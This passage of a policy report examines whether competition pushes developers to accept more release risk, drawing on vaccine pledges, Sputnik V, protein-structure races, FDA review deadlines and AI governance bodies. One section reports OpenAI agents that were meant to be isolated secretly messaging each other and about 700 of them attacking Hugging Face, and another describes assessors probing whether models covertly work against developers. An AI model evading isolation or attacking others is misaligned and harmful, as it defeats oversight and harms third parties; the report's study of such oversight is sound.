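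The promise was credible partly because companies usually announce such applications, so an early one would have been noticed immediately. Each company also had less reason to fear that another signatory would get ahead by applying early. Most importantly, the companies gave up little by keeping the pledge, because the FDA would probably have rejected an early application and only three companies had begun a phase 3 trial in the United States.

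The pledge included no penalty, no inspections and no figures for efficacy or follow-up. It went further than the emergency law, which did not strictly require a phase 3 trial, but no further than the FDA's existing guidance to companies. It would have mattered most if the FDA's leaders had given in to the White House, since officials could hardly authorize a vaccine whose maker refused to submit it. It did not restrain developers in Russia or China, who had not signed.

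AstraZeneca had paused its trial after a volunteer fell ill, and the news broke on the evening of the pledge, according to Health Policy Watch's *Nine Biopharma Companies Sign Pledge To Safely Develop & Deploy A COVID-19 Vaccine*. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial in October, while Pfizer and Moderna continued theirs.

In a trial with tens of thousands of people, some will become seriously ill by coincidence. Both companies paused their trials before they knew whether their vaccine had caused the illness. The pauses are better evidence of restraint than the pledge because the companies lost time against their rivals. But pausing to investigate an unexplained illness is routine in drug trials, and regulators could have ordered it anyway.

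### Sputnik V

President Vladimir Putin announced on 11 August 2020 that Russia had registered the world's first coronavirus vaccine, after less than two months of human testing, according to DW's *Russia approves world's 'first' COVID-19 vaccine, Putin says* (2020). Meduza's *The first vaccine that wasn't* (2020) explained that the registration was only provisional, would expire on 1 January 2021, and resembled the approval China had granted in June to a vaccine for military use.

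The developers, from Moscow's Gamaleya institute, had tested the vaccine in two small studies of 76 healthy adults, only 40 of whom received both doses. Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues (2020) published the results in The Lancet, a medical journal, in September. Every volunteer produced antibodies and none had a serious side effect. But with 76 people, there is a 47% chance of missing a side effect that strikes one person in 100. The FDA's later standard did not apply in Russia, but it shows how much evidence was missing:

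| | What the FDA asked for in October 2020 | What Russia had in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 trial | At least one, with clear results | Not yet begun |
| Efficacy | An estimate of at least 50% | No estimate |
| Follow-up after the last dose | A median of two months | Four weeks at most |
| Vaccinated people monitored for serious side effects | Well over 3,000, for at least a month | 76 |
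| Severe cases in the placebo group | About five, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse | No placebo group |

National prestige is the most likely reason Russia hurried to register Sputnik V. *Sputnik V and Russia's covid-19 vaccine race* (Vlassov, 2021) compares the hurry to the space race that gave the vaccine its name. But Russia later registered two other vaccines after limited trials, when it could no longer be first, so it may have lowered its standard for registration because of the emergency.

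The developers also seem to have timed their announcements to answer competitors. On 9 November Pfizer and BioNTech reported 90% efficacy, based on 94 infections. Two days later the Gamaleya institute claimed 92%, and Science reported that some scientists laughed at the announcement. After Moderna announced 94.5%, the institute produced a figure one point higher, according to an opinion article in The Moscow Times, *Russia's Questionable Claims Overshadow Good Sputnik V Vaccine* (2021).

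The 92% claim rested on only 20 infections, but the small number was not its main weakness. The trial gave the vaccine to three people for every one given a placebo, so the claim implies about four infections in the vaccinated group and 16 in the placebo group. If those counts were right, the true efficacy was probably between 74% and 98%, well above the FDA's minimum.

A more serious problem was that the developers had not planned the analysis in advance. *Data discrepancies and substandard reporting of interim data of Sputnik V* (Bucci, Berkhof and colleagues, 2021) points out that the developers added three interim analyses on 5 November, two months into the trial, and never published the full protocol. Pfizer announced its results, which were already expected, four days later. The first volunteers had joined on 7 September and the doses were 21 days apart, so on 5 November no volunteer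 was yet two months past the second dose.

In February 2021, Logunov, Dolzhikova and colleagues published fuller results in The Lancet, from an interim analysis of the phase 3 trial. Of 14,964 vaccinated people, 16 caught the disease, compared with 62 of 4,902 on placebo. That is an efficacy of 91.6%, with a plausible range of 85.6% to 95.2%. Serious health problems were no more common among the vaccinated.

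Critics doubted the Sputnik V trial data. Bucci and colleagues found totals that did not add up, and noted that the developers had changed the trial's main measure ten days after the trial began. Reported efficacy was also almost the same in all five age groups, between 90.0% and 92.7%. A later analysis described by Chemistry World found that fewer than one trial in 1,000 would produce such uniform results. Bucci and colleagues ran 18 similar tests on other figures from the trial and found no other major abnormality. The European Union's review stalled because the developers had not supplied enough data, according to The Business Standard's *European efforts to assess Russia's Sputnik V vaccine stymied by data gaps*. WHO put its review on hold in October 2021. The vaccine probably worked, but its efficacy is less certain than the published range implies.

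Even if Sputnik V's reported efficacy of 91.6% is exactly right, Russia did not know that when it approved the vaccine in August 2020. Suppose seven in ten vaccines with equally promising early results turn out to be safe and effective. Seven of every ten governments that approved one at that stage would later seem to have made a good decision, although all ten had taken a 30% chance of giving people an ineffective or harmful vaccine.

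Russia also gained little by registering the vaccine early, because it could not make many doses at first. It may have lost some public trust by doing so. Vlassov wrote in 2021 that in some groups of Russians, 70–80% did not plan to be vaccinated or were unsure, though some of them might have refused any vaccine.

### What it cost to come second

The United States and other rich countries bought doses of several leading vaccines in advance. A company with such an order can let a rival launch first and still sell its product. In the release model, a rival's launch raised the firm's cost of delay from $1 million to $3 million a week. If advance orders protect three quarters of the sales that the rival would have taken, the cost rises only to $1.5 million a week, and the firm accepts a risk of 1.5% instead of 3%.

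The terms of an order affect how much a company hurries. If the buyer pays only after a regulator authorizes the vaccine, the company has a strong reason to meet the regulator's standard and little reason to be first. If the buyer can cancel once another supplier delivers, the company again has a reason to hurry. It is hard to tell how much the orders of 2020 influenced companies, because vaccines were so scarce at first that a latecomer could expect to sell its doses anyway.

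Advance orders may also have shifted some of the competition to poorer countries. Rich countries took much of the early supply, which left poorer ones looking for another vaccine. The Moscow Times article called this an opportunity for Russia, since Sputnik V reportedly cost less than $10 a dose and did not need ultra-cold storage.

Most product launches lack the conditions that helped vaccine makers wait. The FDA could already refuse a vaccine and had an accepted way to measure whether one worked, whereas AI companies that propose shared limits would first have to agree on what to measure. The emergency brought public money, and the virus was so widespread that trials could produce results within months. Publicity also helped. The White House cleared the two-month rule a day after The New York Times reported that officials were blocking it (Zimmer and Weiland, 2020). The best-documented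 pressure on the FDA came from an election date, so the agency's resistance is only indirect evidence of how well a release threshold holds when a competitor launches first.

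## Statistical evidence from science and drug approval

Case histories overrepresent launches that went wrong. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a large set of projects first and then comparing the hurried ones with the rest, but they need a score that is comparable across projects. Records from protein research and drug approval both provide one.

### How to score a protein structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which can help chemists design drugs. They grow crystals of a protein, aim X-rays at them and build a model of the molecule that fits the resulting pattern. They then deposit the model in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second.

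In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test whether the contest to be first lowers quality. They combined three scores, none of which depends on how important the protein is:

- Resolution is the finest detail in the X-ray data, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). Below 1.5, scientists can make out individual atoms. Above 4, the positions of single atoms are meaningless.
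- R-free is the mismatch between the model and the tenth or so of the data that scientists set aside while building it. A perfect model scores zero, and a random arrangement of atoms about 0.63.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an unlikely angle, which usually means a mistake.

The archive also records the dates on which a team collected its X-ray data and deposited the structure. The time between these dates covers building the model and writing the paper, but not growing the crystals, which can take the longest. Hill and Stein studied the first structure of each of 20,434 proteins.

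### Which projects attract rivals

Structural biologists are secretive about their work, so Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared. They instead estimated each protein's "potential", or how often other scientists would probably cite the paper on its structure in the first three years. They used a statistical procedure to choose the best predictors from more than 4,000 variables that scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

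The predictions explained only 18% of the variation in citations, but structures with higher predicted potential were more likely to end in a race. Hill and Stein counted a race when a second team had already deposited the same structure by the time the first team's became public. About 10% of structures at the 90th percentile of potential ended in a race, compared with 6% at the 10th percentile.

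Teams finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, a cut of 11%, and the quality score was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, that drop would move a structure from the middle of the field to about the bottom quarter. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations among projects led by the same scientist, which suggests that careless scientists being drawn to famous proteins does not fully explain it. In that same-scientist comparison, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

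Important proteins might also be harder to solve, but adjusting for molecular size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth.

### Laboratories with less reason to race

Scientists who care less about being first provide a better test of whether difficulty explains the lower quality of work on important proteins. Structural-genomics groups receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins are simply harder, the quality of these groups' work should drop on them by about as much as other laboratories' does.

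| High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 2.5 months less | Almost 2 months more | Over 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

Hill and Stein prefer the 0.4 figure because it removes any effect of difficulty that both groups share. They think it probably understates the effect of competition, since the genomics groups cared somewhat about priority too. But it could overstate the effect if the genomics groups' larger teams helped them most on the hardest proteins. On low-potential proteins, the two kinds of laboratory did work of similar quality.

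The genomics groups were also more than a year faster on average, and their work was no worse. They were probably faster in part because they often deposited a structure without writing a paper.

The results are weaker for actual races. Among the other laboratories, teams in a race finished about five months sooner than the rest, but their work was only 0.02 standard deviations lower in quality, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein argue that scientists hurry when they suspect they have rivals, and that actual races are a poor measure of that suspicion.

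To get around this, they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to end in a race, and the estimates imply that this extra competition shortens the work by about two months and lowers its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The method assumes that competition is the only reason work on human proteins differs in quality from work on other proteins. That is hard to prove, though human proteins are, if anything, slightly simpler.

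### Less time, but nearly as many checks

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined that they had preliminary results for a project. Some read that another team was very probably working on something similar, while others read that very probably no one else was. Those who expected a rival thought they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others.

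Although their schedules were a third shorter, these scientists scored only 3.4% lower on an index of planned quality checks. The cuts were larger, between 5% and 10%, for the most substantial checks, such as repeating key experiments. Skipping whole checks can hardly account for all the time saved, so the scientists may have planned to work longer hours, drop other projects or do each check less thoroughly. The survey had no question about this.

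Random assignment makes the survey better evidence of cause and effect than the archive, but people may not do what they say they would. Hill and Stein repeated the survey in other fields, from ecology to social psychology, and 10 of the 11 estimates pointed to fewer checks. Fewer than one in ten of the researchers they contacted gave complete answers.

### What it cost to repair hurried work

Designing a drug around a protein requires a structure with a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better, though a rougher one may be enough to explain what the protein does. About 35% of the structures from laboratories outside the genomics groups did not reach that resolution. Later teams recovered roughly three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a completely new experiment.

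Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if the cost per structure is also uncertain. The middle of the range is similar to the $3 billion cost of the Human Genome Project. The higher figures are hard to accept as a cost of racing because they include all 54,816 repeated structures, and only about 20,400 of those improved quality. Hill and Stein do not subtract the benefit of having a first version sooner, and they decline to say whether science has too much competition.

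Rushing does less harm when other people can build on the first version. Hill and Stein give the example of an ornithologist who surveyed proteins from over 700 species of bird. If he had published early with only 350, a colleague could have added the rest without repeating any of his work.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees also set target dates for the agency's decisions. The FDA had six months to review a priority drug and 12 months to review a standard one, and the standard target fell to ten months in 1997. Missing too many of these dates could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees.

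Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, show that the deadlines changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, its chance of approval had fallen to a twelfth of that peak. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed, and when the deadline for standard drugs moved from twelve months to ten, their peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth.

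The political scientists then compared what later happened to drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with what happened to those it approved at other times. Their main sample was 337 new drugs from 1993 to 2007. The ranges below are calculated from their published standard errors.

| Later event | Drugs approved just before a deadline, compared with others | Plausible range |
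|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts (247 drugs) | 1.7 times the rate | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Company stops selling a dose or form | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are wide because serious safety problems are rare. If 1% of other drugs were withdrawn, 6.9 times the odds would mean that about 6.5% of the deadline drugs were withdrawn, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5% to 24%. The result for discontinued doses and forms could easily be due to chance.

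Difficult applications might use up all the available time, and those drugs would have caused more trouble even without a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty, its priority status and the company's experience. They also compared the deadline drugs with drugs that had waited a similar time before the 1992 law, and the pattern remained. That comparison helps, but doctors and regulators got better at detecting side effects over those years, which would make the newer drugs look worse.

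The damage may come from the last stage of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, agency staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs with a deadline were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Approval just before the deadline may have reduced that chance further, but only one of their two models gave a clear result.

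In 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published an earlier analysis of review deadlines and drug safety that started a debate with FDA officials. The 2012 paper covers more years and measures safety in several ways. But Carpenter led both, so the later paper does not independently confirm the earlier one.

Informal deadlines may have a similar effect. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021), a Washington think tank, describes a study of drugs that regulators rushed to approve by the end of a month or year, though no rule required them to. It estimates that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, a range so wide that it is only a rough guide.

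The brief also argues that even if regulators are so cautious that a little haste does no harm, it makes no sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up in December. Likewise, a company that tests its products for too long should shorten the tests for all of them, including those with no new rival.

### What carries over to a rival's launch

Unlike a company facing a rival's launch, the FDA had no competitor, knew its deadline in advance, and could meet it by either approving or refusing a drug. Once it had missed the deadline, it had less reason to hurry, whereas a company may keep losing customers every week after a rival's product goes on sale.

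The drug approval findings are most relevant when a company faces a fixed launch date and its reviewers get the test results late. OpenAI's safety panel faced these conditions before the release of GPT-4o.

The race game of Fernández Domingos and Han more closely resembles a contest between AI developers, since each player took the role of a company developing a technology. But every player had a rival, and the experimenters varied only the maximum risk of a setback. The game therefore can't show whether people with a rival are less careful than people without one. It also rewarded haste heavily. If the opponent played safe, an unsafe step earned 2.4 points and a safe step earned 1. If the opponent did not, an unsafe step earned 2 points and a safe step earned 0.6.

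Players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe step, and this result held in every version of the analysis. The evidence that falling behind made them reckless is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Players' scores on a separate test of how much they liked to gamble did not predict who would play unsafely. This may be because the situation matters more than temperament, or because the test measured temperament badly.

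### How large the effect seems

The modest effect for proteins and the large effect for drugs may be more alike than they look, because a small fall in average quality can greatly increase the number of very bad results. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the worst 1% of products fail dangerously. If average quality dropped by 0.4 standard deviations, as it did for the proteins, about 2.7% would fail dangerously. That increase is close to the one in black-box warnings, although a protein's quality score measures something very different from a drug's safety.

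The effect was weak or absent where scientists had little to gain by being first, as with obscure proteins. A company might likewise hurry its main product after a rival's launch but still test a minor one as carefully as before.

These studies record how the work turned out, not how much risk anyone had agreed to accept, so none of them measures a technology firm's release threshold. A hurried reviewer may apply the same standard as before but miss more faults, which would harm more patients even though the reviewer had not knowingly accepted a higher risk. To distinguish missed faults from a lowered standard, researchers would need firms' own risk estimates from before release, on a common scale like the one the Protein Data Bank provides for structures from every laboratory.

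## Boards, committees, regulators and agreements that can stop a release

A company can overrule reviewers who find a fault before a release. Two Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard, and the company released it anyway. Whether a company keeps its release threshold after a rival's launch therefore depends partly on who can refuse a release and whether anyone can overrule them.

Several groups that oversee AI companies can test a model, question staff or publish what they find, but far fewer have the authority to block a release.

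| Who | Power over a release | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises company leaders | Reviews test results for major models |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Two formal requests for a delay |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Indirect, because it elects most of the board | No known delay |
| Outside assessors working inside OpenAI | None, but they can publish findings | Four agreements in November 2026 |
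| US government | Has ordered a company to restrict models already on sale | Claude Fable 5 was offline for 18 days |

### Who pays for a delay

In the running example of the release model, a rival's launch triples the cost of delay to $3 million a week, and the firm accepts a 3% risk instead of 1%. Committee members who own no shares and earn no bonus from the launch lose nothing to the rival, so they have no reason to accept more than 1%.

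If committee members see no harm in delay, the formula gives a threshold of zero and they never approve anything. The FDA avoids this by weighing a medicine's benefits to patients against its risks. A committee that can stop an AI release also needs a reason to approve one, such as a duty to consider what customers lose by waiting.

A law or agreement that binds every competitor reduces what a firm loses by waiting. If nobody may launch for another five weeks, no customer leaves for a rival's new product during that time, so even managers who want to beat their rivals have less reason to hurry.

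A right to look mainly affects what a firm expects to lose from an incident. Suppose outsiders' reports would double that loss, because the firm could no longer claim it had not known about the danger. After the rival's launch, the firm would then accept a 1.5% risk and test for 4.9 weeks, instead of accepting 3% and testing for 1.4 weeks if nobody was looking. That is a large improvement, but the risk is still above the original 1%.

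### Committees inside the company

By this reasoning, an internal committee such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the weakest protection, because it answers to the leaders who are under pressure to launch.

Company leaders can also change what a committee does. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors OpenAI's corporate structure, compared the company's *Preparedness Framework* with its newer *Frontier Governance Framework* and found the newer one weaker on several points:

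| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of capability | OpenAI stops further development until it has suitable safeguards | No equivalent commitment |
| Outside tests | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations |
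| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |

OpenAI describes the newer document as a legal baseline and continues to use the older one where its own practices go further. California can penalize the company for breaking the newer document, but the stronger promises, including the one to stop development, are in the older one, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily.

OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer framework and decides which are necessary. It presents material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the published procedure does not mention a vote or a veto.

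### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release. It is part of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and remained under the foundation's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. When the company's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

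In terms of the release model, the attorneys general told directors to disregard sales lost to a delay. The arrangement is also harder for managers to reverse than an internal policy, because OpenAI would have to answer to two states.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, considers the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but found Kolter's account encouraging.

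No board is publicly known to have permanently blocked an AI model's release, and Kolter's testimony appears to be the only public evidence of a board committee delaying one. He did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance from OpenAI's managers could mean that they respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to bother them. Without dates, outsiders cannot tell whether any delay came just after a rival's launch, which would have tested whether managers accept delays under competitive pressure.

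Committee members may also feel more commercial pressure to avoid delays than the rules were meant to allow. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed to have at least one more nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, but had not yet named one. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The nonprofit owns a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $200 billion, so anything that hurts sales may leave it with less to give away. Directors must ignore this when they judge safety, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

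A shortage of staff may matter as much as any conflict of interest. The committee's members all work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to support them. A part-time committee without full-time staff depends on the company's employees to tell it when something is wrong.

Those employees misjudged the events that led to the attack on Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026. Groups of OpenAI's agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI realized its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

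It isn't known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee oversees development as well as release, so it could have intervened, but none of these decisions came with a launch date that would have prompted a review. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

The limits of the committee's power are also unclear. OpenAI has not published the contract terms that define a "safety and security" decision, or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that these rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner.

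Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, could try to stop a release less directly, by putting pressure on the directors or eventually replacing them. That could change how the company approaches its next few models, but it would probably be too slow to stop a release due next week.

### Outside testers

American and British government institutes have tested several AI models before release, usually by agreement with the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI described such testing of o3, by governments and private groups, as "an additional layer of validation" and said it reported the testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

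A company gives up little control if it decides what outside testers see and what they may publish. OpenAI decided both for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

Testing a finished model may also come too late, because a model can do damage inside a company long before customers get it. The Hugging Face attack happened during development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught it. Much of the danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which a tester cannot learn by sending the model questions. Apollo is paid to test AI models and would gain work from deeper access, but the attack supports its argument.

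In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
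| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of these projects in more detail. Apollo considers it essential to have the right to explain publicly what it could not examine.

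The assessors have much less freedom than employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging service. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

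Casual conversations matter because the early warnings before the Hugging Face attack were scattered among several teams. An assessor who can interview only approved people may never meet the engineer who noticed something odd in May.

Apollo's publication terms look better than METR's were in June. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit them, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's promise and that Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

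None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessors' work "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. Publicity can still put pressure on companies. According to NPR, a November report by METR on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research led some people in the field to call for new regulation. But that pressure comes after the company has made the decision under review, so it applies to future releases.

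### Laws and government orders

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a company to follow its own published framework. This gives some legal force to OpenAI's promise not to release a model with an unacceptable level of risk, but OpenAI still decides what level is acceptable. The law is therefore more effective at making companies follow their rules than at preventing them from writing loose ones.

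The European Union's code of practice also relies largely on companies' own assessments. For EU purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee risk. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and says it will revise the report after a serious incident if its reasons for calling the risk acceptable no longer hold. If regulators can compare dated versions from before and after a rival's launch, they could see whether the company changed how much risk it accepts.

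The strongest known use of the power to stop a release was the US government order that led Anthropic to take its new models offline for 18 days in June 2026. The government had no share in Anthropic's sales and did not need the company's consent, but it acted after the release and against only one company.

Companies disagree about whether outside testers should routinely have the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's proposal, an outside evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. It would require tests for risks related to hacking, biological weapons, loss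 of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthropic's proposal is closer to how the FDA handles medicines, and would give the decision to people who lose nothing when a customer switches chatbots. It would also need an agreed standard. The institute points out that even OpenAI's less demanding plan depends on definitions of danger and assessor organizations, most of which do not exist yet.

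Congress could weaken the state laws before it creates anything stronger. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that a safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that companies should also remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. That liability would still give firms a reason to guard against dangers the regulator has missed. If compliance protected companies from lawsuits, their expected loss from an incident would fall, and their thresholds for acceptable risk would rise.

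### The White House accord

For now, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

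In early December the companies each agreed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. By the end of January, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and to aim for a meeting at which an independent board committee reviews compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

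None of these steps gives anyone the power to stop a release, but a board committee that meets regularly and receives an auditor's report is better placed to object than one that learns of a problem from the press. Much will depend on whether the auditor reports to the committee or to the managers who want to launch.

President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a commercial reason to expose a company that breaks its commitments, which an auditor paid by that company may lack. But they see little of each other's internal testing, and they could all gain from a standard that is easy to meet. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, have not signed the accord.

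### Proposals to slow down together

Several proposals in 2026 tried to reduce the pressure to hurry for every developer at once. In July, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. More than 1,100 AI workers signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief.

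AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, may build AI above a given level of capability. Such a limit applies earlier than a ban on release, so it would suit a danger that can appear during training.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes placing evaluators inside companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI development, and coordinating with China on safety. The next day, Altman supported the idea of pacing and accepted that it would have drawbacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

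In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control of the overall pace. Under it, the government could block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

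Anthropic, acting alone, postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and the quality of its alignment work. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The release model would predict a shorter wait alone (14 days) than under a law (60 to 90 days), because a company loses less by waiting when its rivals must wait too.

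Amodei argues that voluntary caution can also spread through the job market. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If he is right, the skilled recruits a careful company gains partly make up for the sales it loses. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that when a company stays ahead of its competitors to set an example, it pushes them to develop faster.

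The table applies the release model to an agreement that covers only some competitors. A rival's launch adds $2 million a week to the firm's cost of delay, and the agreement removes the part of that added cost due to rivals who must also wait.

| Share of the lost sales that the agreement protects | Cost of delay per week | Risk accepted | Weeks of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 3% | 1.4 |
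| Half | $2 million | 2% | 3.5 |
| Nine tenths | $1.2 million | 1.2% | 6.0 |
| All | $1 million | 1% | 6.9 |

If American companies lose customers mostly to each other, an American law could therefore relieve much of the competitive pressure to release products, even if China did not adopt similar rules. It would do less to ease the fear that a foreign government will gain a military advantage, which the table does not cover.

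### Regulatory capture, competition law and verification

Critics suspect the companies want rules that suit themselves. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves current positions.

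Altman and Musk also responded favorably to the September plan, which counts against the simplest suspicion, that it would keep their companies stuck behind Anthropic. All the large developers could still benefit if compliance cost too much for smaller ones. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. The best answer to the charge of regulatory capture is to have someone other than the companies write the tests and decide who passes, which Anthropic's proposal for government testing would allow.

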